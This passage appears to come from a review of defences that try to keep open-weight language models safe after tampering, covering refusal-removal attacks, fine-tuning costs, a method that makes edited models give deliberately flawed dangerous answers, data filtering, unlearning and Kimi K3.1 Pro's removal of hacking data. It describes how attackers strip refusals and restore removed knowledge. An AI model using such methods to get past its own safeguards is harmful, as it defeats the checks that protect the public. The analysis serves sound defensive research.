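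Muhamed and colleagues tested their decoys more severely than most inventors test their own defences. The automated tool succeeded 18% of the time, and an attacker who adapted to the defence succeeded up to 65% of the time. The adaptive attacker's success rate reached 58% even against the best retrained defence, so none of the defences withstood the attack. The 1.8% in the table above comes from a version with a single decoy signal, while the adaptive attacker faced a version with more varied decoys. More variety weakens the protection against simple edits, so a developer can't get the best figure from both tests in one model.

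Whether a defence appears to work can also depend on the strength of the attack. Hossain and colleagues tuned a defence called Booster on Qwen3-8B against mild fine-tuning, with at most 64 training steps and only 2% harmful data. The harmfulness score after the attack fell from 0.56 to 0.07. Under full-strength fine-tuning, no version of Booster or TAR that they had tuned this way kept the score below 0.82. A developer who saw only the mild test would badly underestimate the risk of releasing the model.

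Results can differ just as much between models. RepBend, which changes how a model represents harmful requests, cut the success rate of direct edits on Llama 3 8B from 85% to 5%. On a Mistral model, the rate fell only from 86% to 81%.

Even tests of the same defence on the same model can give different results. Circuit breakers disrupt a model's internal processing when it begins a harmful answer. Muhamed and colleagues found that this defence reduced the success rate of direct edits on Llama 3 8B to 1.1%, one of the best results in their study, but Truong found that it gave the same model no benefit. The two studies used different measures, and Truong's edit seems to have been milder, since the undefended model still had a positive refusal score afterwards.

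A single measure of harm can also reward a defence for breaking the model, because a judge that looks for harmful content will count nonsense as safe. Brugere and colleagues therefore combine harm with usefulness:

score = (1 − harm) × lowest quality measure × share of knowledge kept

The quality measures are the share of answers that are coherent, the share that address the question, and the share of harmless requests that the model doesn't refuse. On Qwen2.5 7B, refusal aliases had an average harm of 0.06, slightly better than INSEP's 0.08. But just 53% of the model's answers addressed the question, and it kept only 85% of its score on a knowledge test. The combined score is 0.94 × 0.53 × 0.85 ≈ 0.42, below the undefended model's 0.47. One model with refusal aliases produced a string of repeated document numbers when asked how to make a replica document for a prank.

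INSEP scored highest on this measure, averaging 0.80 across eight models, compared with 0.56 for the next-best defence. However, its inventors also designed the score, and they ran the rival methods at their default settings. When they tuned several of the defences on Qwen2.5 7B, circuit breakers rose from 0.46 to 0.76, still below INSEP's score but much closer to it. The prompts used to attack the models also largely overlapped with INSEP's training data, although the researchers report that the defence held when an attacker used entirely separate prompts.

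Few tests cover both main ways of removing refusals, fine-tuning the model and removing its refusal direction. Brugere and colleagues did not try fine-tuning, and Muhamed and colleagues assumed that the attacker wouldn't use it. Hossain and colleagues did not try removing the refusal direction. An attacker can use either, so a developer needs results for both before relying on a defence.

Inventors' and outside testers' results differ most for fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues reviewed this research and found that inventors often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, whereas outside testers have found that the best methods resist only several hundred. A few hundred steps on a small model take little time or money. The defence may still deter a casual user, but breaking it does not require the scarce data or large computing budget that would exclude most attackers.

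### Letting the edit succeed

*Fool's Gold* (Russinovich, 2026) assumes attackers will remove a model's refusals and tries to make the edited model useless to them. The method trains a model to behave normally until someone edits out its refusals, and then to answer dangerous requests with fluent instructions that contain a critical mistake. An attacker who can't tell which answers are wrong has to check all of them, and acting on a wrong one wastes time and materials.

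During training, the software simulates the edit and teaches the edited model to give these false answers. It also trains the unedited model to keep refusing dangerous requests and answering harmless ones as before. Russinovich tested the principle with a harmless marker phrase in place of false instructions. After training under the simulated edit, a Qwen3 model wrote the marker in 0.55% of its answers before a real edit and 99.98% afterwards. With ordinary training, the figures were 78% before and 0.14% after.

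Russinovich then applied the full method to eight models, focusing on chemical and biological hazards. The method met the targets set in advance on seven. After editing, those seven gave fatally flawed answers to 51 to 90% of dangerous requests, meaning that the procedure would fail and a layperson would not know why. These rates were 27 to 84 percentage points higher than for edited models without the defence. The eighth model, Qwen3.5-9B, gave such answers only 20% of the time.

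The usual measures of attack success would not detect this effect. The edited models comply with nearly every request, so a test that counts compliance would show the defence failing completely. In most comparisons, a separate grader also rated the false answers about as highly as answers from undefended models.

Much of the evidence against the method comes from Russinovich's own tests. False answers do not always prevent an attacker from recovering the truth. In a test with 24 requests per model, a persistent attacker could assemble a complete, correct procedure for two requests with Qwen3-14B and for 15 with Qwen3.5-27B. An attacker with another source of technical information can also undo much of the effect. In one experiment, such information reduced the share of fatally flawed answers from 83% to 30%.

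A wrong procedure may also be more dangerous than a correct one. In an audit, 6.9% of the defended models' answers were judged capable of increasing the hazard, compared with 1.3% of the answers that undefended models got wrong on their own. Russinovich has not released any of the defended models and says the study does not show how to make the false answers reliably safe.

People with no harmful purpose could receive the false answers too. They might download a modified copy without knowing how it would behave, and the errors spread beyond the chemical and biological requests used in training to other harmful procedures. Security teams that use stripped models for authorised work could also be affected. Russinovich recommends a warning on the model's page, which would also alert attackers but would not tell them which answers are false. Even without an edit, the defence may reduce accuracy,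 since the defended gpt-oss-20b gave wrong values for ordinary laboratory procedures about 5 percentage points more often than the original.

Developers and outside auditors remove refusals to find out what a model can do, and a model trained to resist this could appear less capable than it is. Auditors would need to know about the defence, or have access to the original model, to interpret their results.

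The size of the benefit is uncertain because an AI judge, GPT-4.1, decided which answers had fatal flaws. A human expert confirmed 86% of the flaws the judge found in a sample, but also found flaws in many answers the judge had passed. Adjusting for the expert's verdicts roughly halves the estimated benefit.

The method doesn't prevent jailbreaks, and it doesn't help if the original version is already public. It also leaves the dangerous knowledge in the weights. The false answers still gave 12 to 37% of the critical details correctly in the models where Russinovich could measure this reliably, compared with about 52% in answers from undefended models.

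## Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the model

If a model never learned how to do something dangerous, an attacker who removes its refusals gets a model that complies but can give little useful help. On Dombrowski and colleagues' measure, protecting refusals is meant to keep the compliance rate low, while leaving knowledge out lowers accuracy, which editing the refusal direction cannot raise.

The attacker then has to teach the model the missing subject. That takes suitable documents, more computing power, and enough expertise to judge whether the model has learned anything. Researchers disagree about how much this hinders attackers. Leaving knowledge out also suits some dangers much better than others.

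### Filtering and unlearning

Developers can try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model in two ways. Data filtering removes documents about a dangerous subject from the data before training. Unlearning trains a finished model further to erase or suppress knowledge acquired in the original training.

Unlearning is cheaper than filtering for a developer that already has a model. Casper and colleagues point out that a developer that filters its training data badly may discover the mistake only at the end of a long training run, and may have to start again.

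However, knowledge that developers try to erase often comes back. Circuit breaking, which is also used to protect refusals, was the strongest unlearning method in earlier tests of resistance to tampering. It trains a model so that text on the dangerous subject produces activations at right angles to the original ones, while activations for other text barely change. O'Brien and colleagues applied it to a model that contained some sensitive biological knowledge, then fine-tuned the model on Wikipedia articles unrelated to biology, and the knowledge quickly returned. A company that adapted such a model for harmless work could therefore undo the safeguard by accident.

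The same Wikipedia training had no effect on the biology scores of models that had never seen the sensitive documents.

### The Deep Ignorance experiment

Those models come from *Deep Ignorance*, in which O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch. The models had the same design, and each was trained on 550 billion tokens of text. One was trained on unfiltered text, and for the others the researchers first removed documents related to biological threats.

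The filter has two stages. The first searches each document for words from a list that a language model compiled from about 24,000 documents on the subject. This takes very little computing, and about 92% of the pretraining documents passed without further checks. The second stage runs a small classifier on the flagged documents to determine which to remove. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing as training the model. It took a day and a half on 80 H100s, which would cost about $7,900 at the October 2026 rental price.

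A larger drawback is that the filter discards harmless text. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every document that the word list flagged, which was 8.4% of the pretraining set. In the final phase of training, the word list alone removed 9.4% of documents and the full filter removed 5.0%, so the classifier cleared nearly half of the flagged documents. The researchers chose to err on the side of removing too much.

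O'Brien and colleagues tested what the models had learned with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to threats but not dangerous in itself. Someone who always picks the longest of the four answers gets 46% right, compared with an expected 25% for random guessing, so the researchers made two stricter versions. One left out questions that other language models could answer from the options alone. The other scored each possible answer separately, so that the model couldn't compare them.

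The filtered models scored lower than the unfiltered model on the first version, but slightly higher than models with circuit breaking. On the second version, they did no better than chance. Filtering did not appear to reduce ability in other subjects, common-sense reasoning or reading comprehension.

### Resistance to fine-tuning

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models the missing subject by fine-tuning each one for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of scientific text about it. They did this four times, twice adjusting all of the model's parameters and twice training a small add-on, which takes less compute. The filtered models resisted the attack throughout, and lasted more than ten times as long as models protected only by training done after the initial training.

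They did worse against one of the other attacks, which altered the model's activations instead of its weights. This attack was surprisingly effective at raising scores on the multiple-choice questions, but it failed when the model had to judge each answer separately. The researchers suspect that the models learned tricks for answering multiple-choice questions instead of learning biology.

In the last phase of training, the team also tried to strengthen the filter by adding documents with false information about biological threats. This didn't work, and often raised the filtered models' scores on the biology test. The researchers think the false documents may have made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

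The number of steps is a poor measure of an attack's effort, as Casper and colleagues imply when they warn of attacks that take minutes and cost tens of dollars. The filtered models withstood ten thousand steps, far more than the few hundred that other safeguards have survived. That attack took longer than minutes, about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 processors. Those 34 processor-hours would cost $93 at the October price for an H100, and somewhat more for the faster H200. The same attack on a model with 70 billion parameters would need about ten times as much computing and cost roughly $950.

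Many individuals and any professional team could afford either sum. The attack also used less than a thousandth as much text as the model's original training, so an attacker with a larger budget could fine-tune for much longer than the researchers did. This amount of fine-tuning was not enough, but the experiment doesn't show how much would be.

Getting the right text may be a bigger obstacle than the computing. O'Brien and colleagues already had a collection of relevant papers, which its owners share with researchers who register. An attacker without such a collection would have to know which papers matter.

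### Whether missing knowledge explains the resistance

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* that the amount of information in a model does not determine how quickly an attacker can teach it something. They dispute the natural explanation for these results, which is that the filtered models relearn slowly because they have so much to learn.

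Their simplest example is a model with one adjustable number, a. The input x is either 1 or −1, and the right answer is always the same as the input. The model's output and its error are:

output = a × x

error = ½(a − 1)²

A model that contains no information about a task can still be one training step away from doing it perfectly. Suppose the developer releases the model with a = 0. Its output is then 0 for both inputs, so by any measure it contains no information about the right answer. But the slope of the error at a = 0 is −1, so a single training step of size 1 moves a to 1, and the model is then always right.

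A second example shows that two models with the same information can relearn at different speeds. This time the model's output is a single number that starts at 0. It trains on one dangerous example, whose label is either 1 or −1, and three harmless examples, whose labels are all 0. Each step moves the number halfway towards the label.

If the dangerous example comes last and its label is 1, the number ends at 0.5. If it comes first, the number rises to 0.5 and the harmless examples then reduce it to 0.25, 0.125 and 0.0625. Either way the number is positive, and it would be negative if the label were −1, so anyone can work out the label from its sign. The two models therefore hold the same information about the dangerous example. But an attacker who retrains them on that example, again moving halfway at each step, needs two steps to get within 0.15 of the label if the example originally came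 last, and three if it came first.

Rosati and colleagues saw a similar pattern in a small language model. The model tended to relearn a task faster when the material for that task had come later in its original training.

They also tested the argument on two of O'Brien and colleagues' models, the unfiltered one and the one with the strictest filter. Before attacking the filtered model, they made a change to its weights that took little compute and left its outputs exactly the same. They then trained it for 293 steps on questions from the biology test. The table gives the accuracy after training, averaged over three runs, on the questions used in the attack and on 100 others they had set aside.

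| Model | Questions used in the attack | Questions set aside |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, after the change | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Unfiltered, after a change meant to slow it down | 61.5% | 42.7% |

After the researchers made the change, the filtered model caught up with the unfiltered one on the questions used in the attack. A similar change to the unfiltered model slowed its learning. It then took 225 steps to reach 60% accuracy instead of 125, while the ordinary filtered model took 150. Slow relearning therefore does not prove that knowledge is missing, since nobody had removed any from the unfiltered model.

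Rosati and colleagues go further in their introduction, suggesting that filtering may do little or nothing to resist tampering. Their experiment is too small to support that. A model can get better at questions it has trained on by memorising the answers, so questions held out of training are a better test of what it has learned. On those, the filtered model still trailed by six questions out of 100 after the change, but results varied by about as much from run to run, so the gap is weak evidence in either direction.

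The comparison is also uneven because the researchers used the change that speeds up learning only on the filtered model. It might have helped the unfiltered model too, which would have restored some or all of the gap. They also used the full set of biology questions, including those with the flaw that O'Brien and colleagues had tried to avoid. The ordinary filtered model scored 45.3% on the questions set aside, about what someone would get by always choosing the longest answer.

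The attack lasted 293 steps, compared with 10,000 in the original, and trained the models on quiz questions instead of scientific papers. It therefore doesn't show that an attacker could quickly restore a broad understanding of the subject.

The paper's mathematics does support its more careful claim that removing information cannot by itself guarantee slow relearning. Rosati and colleagues accept that filtering and unlearning may still slow an attacker down. Before reporting how many training steps it takes a model to relearn the removed information, a developer should let testers convert the model into whatever equivalent form learns fastest, since a real attacker could do the same.

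Unlearning does no better on this test. Rosati and colleagues taught a very small language model to sort news articles into categories, then trained it to forget two of them. Its accuracy on those two fell from 92% to 53%, close to guessing, but it relearned them in about 250 steps. In one run, a change that preserved the model's outputs cut relearning from 280 steps to 25.

A copy that had never learned the categories needed only about 75 steps, fewer than the model that had been made to forget them. General language training had apparently already given it most of what the task required. The comparison is rough because the two models differed in other ways, but it illustrates a problem for filtering as well, since a model may need very little extra training in a subject close to what it has already learned.

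### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot made the most prominent attempt to limit a frontier-scale open model by removing data. In October 2026 it introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro, a successor to the model that Agarwal and the two government institutes had tested. The company cut hacking data before releasing the weights, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026).

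Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot noticed the model becoming steadily better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities as the amount of later training increased. Moonshot traced the improvement to security-related text in the general data used midway through training and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for doing them well. It removed the security material from both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

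The company then compared the version for release with one trained on the full data. The test used recently disclosed vulnerabilities in widely used software, including the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, the finished program and a short hint, and had to gain the ability to run any code on the target. Within three attempts, the version trained on the full data solved 90.5% of the tasks and the version for release solved 81.0%.

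Filtering doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but the model still solved about four out of five. Maier calls the comparison rare and valuable, but notes that the released model is still much better at these tasks than its predecessor.

There are at least two possible reasons why so much of the ability survived. General programming skill may be enough for most of these tasks, in which case removing security material can never achieve much. The filter may also have been applied too late. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as a version of Kimi K3 with far more post-training, so it would have started with whatever K3 had learned about security in its original pretraining. Moonshot's comparison can't separate the two explanations. A developer would have to filter the data from the start of pretraining, as O'Brien and colleagues did,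 which would be much more expensive.

The figures come from Moonshot's own test, and results for the earlier model, Kimi K3, can't be used to check them because they come from a different test. The joint assessment by UK AISI and CAISI gave Kimi K3 an overall score of 32.2%, against an average of 76.2% for the best American models (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).

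The 81.0% figure is also for the model as released, before anyone has fine-tuned it. An attacker could try to restore the rest of its performance by training it on security material, which is easy to find because defenders publish so much of it. But the model already does well enough that many attackers would have no reason to do this.

Moonshot says it does not want open weights to push the limits of what AI can do in cyberattacks. It defends the release of K3.1 Pro by arguing that the model stays behind closed models that have been public for at least three months, not that it is bad at hacking. It also argues that open access helps defenders, such as teams checking old software that rarely gets a security review. This is a reasonable principle, but the same level of skill carries more risk in a model whose users nobody can monitor.

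### Facts, skills and willingness

The two cases had such different results partly because of their subjects. Specialist biology fits Thinking Machines' hypothesis that some dangerous abilities depend on specific facts. Casper and colleagues conclude from the research so far that filtering can produce durable safeguards when it removes the data for an entire field of science or engineering.

Filtering training data seems to work less well for narrower subjects. Casper and colleagues cite work in which filtering out a niche scientific topic did not produce a lasting safeguard, and they read OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss as showing that its filter was ineffective. Narrow filters may fail because a model can infer a small amount of missing material from related subjects. Language models are good at combining scattered information into conclusions that no single document contains. A developer therefore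 has to choose between a narrow filter that may not last and a broad one that makes the model less useful to biologists and doctors.

Knowledge of hacking is harder to isolate because someone who repairs a vulnerability needs to understand it about as well as someone who exploits it, and both need to be good programmers. Casper and colleagues list this as an open question, and the results for K3.1 Pro are not encouraging. A developer could probably weaken the model's hacking ability much further by removing more of its programming data, but programming is one of the main reasons people use the model.

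Filtering is least suited to removing a model's general willingness to help with harmful requests, because an attacker can restore it with a few examples. Casper and colleagues report that filtering for toxic content or for readiness to refuse has not produced lasting safeguards. A filtered model could still write threats, propaganda or fraudulent emails, since these require no specialist knowledge.

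It is also unclear how well the biology results will hold for larger models. O'Brien and colleagues trained small models and stopped once the unfiltered version could answer half of the original biology questions. Larger models can often learn more from fewer examples, so a few documents that slip through the filter could matter more. A filter for a commercial model must also work in many languages, and on images as well as text. Casper and colleagues say it is unknown whether more capable models will need much more extensive filtering.

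### Knowledge that users supply

Even a perfectly filtered model can use information given to it in a prompt. O'Brien and colleagues used another AI model to help write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. They gave their models the questions alone, then with the relevant abstract. The filtered models did well when they had the abstract because they could still understand a text and draw the answer from it.

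This matters because many people now run models as agents that can search the web or a folder of documents. An attacker who gives a filtered model access to documents containing the missing knowledge may not need to retrain it.

O'Brien and colleagues reply that a model adds little in such cases, since someone who can find the right paper can also read it. That is persuasive for a question with a one-line answer, but less so for a long project, in which a capable model could compare dozens of papers, explain them to a beginner and notice mistakes. Their test measured only whether a model could find an answer in a short passage, so it doesn't show how much a filtered model could help with that kind of work.

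Unlike filtering, circuit breaking often stopped models from answering the biology questions even when they were given the abstract, apparently because it disrupts how the model processes the subject at all. Combining the two defences also gave better protection than either alone against some other attacks, including prompts that contained a series of worked examples. But when the researchers fine-tuned the models and then gave them the abstracts, none of the defences worked, alone or in combination.

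A closed model's ability to use supplied documents can be an advantage. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a developer could train a model without the dangerous material, keep that material in a separate database, and give the model access to it only when vetted scientists are using the model. With an open-weight model, the user decides which documents it can read.
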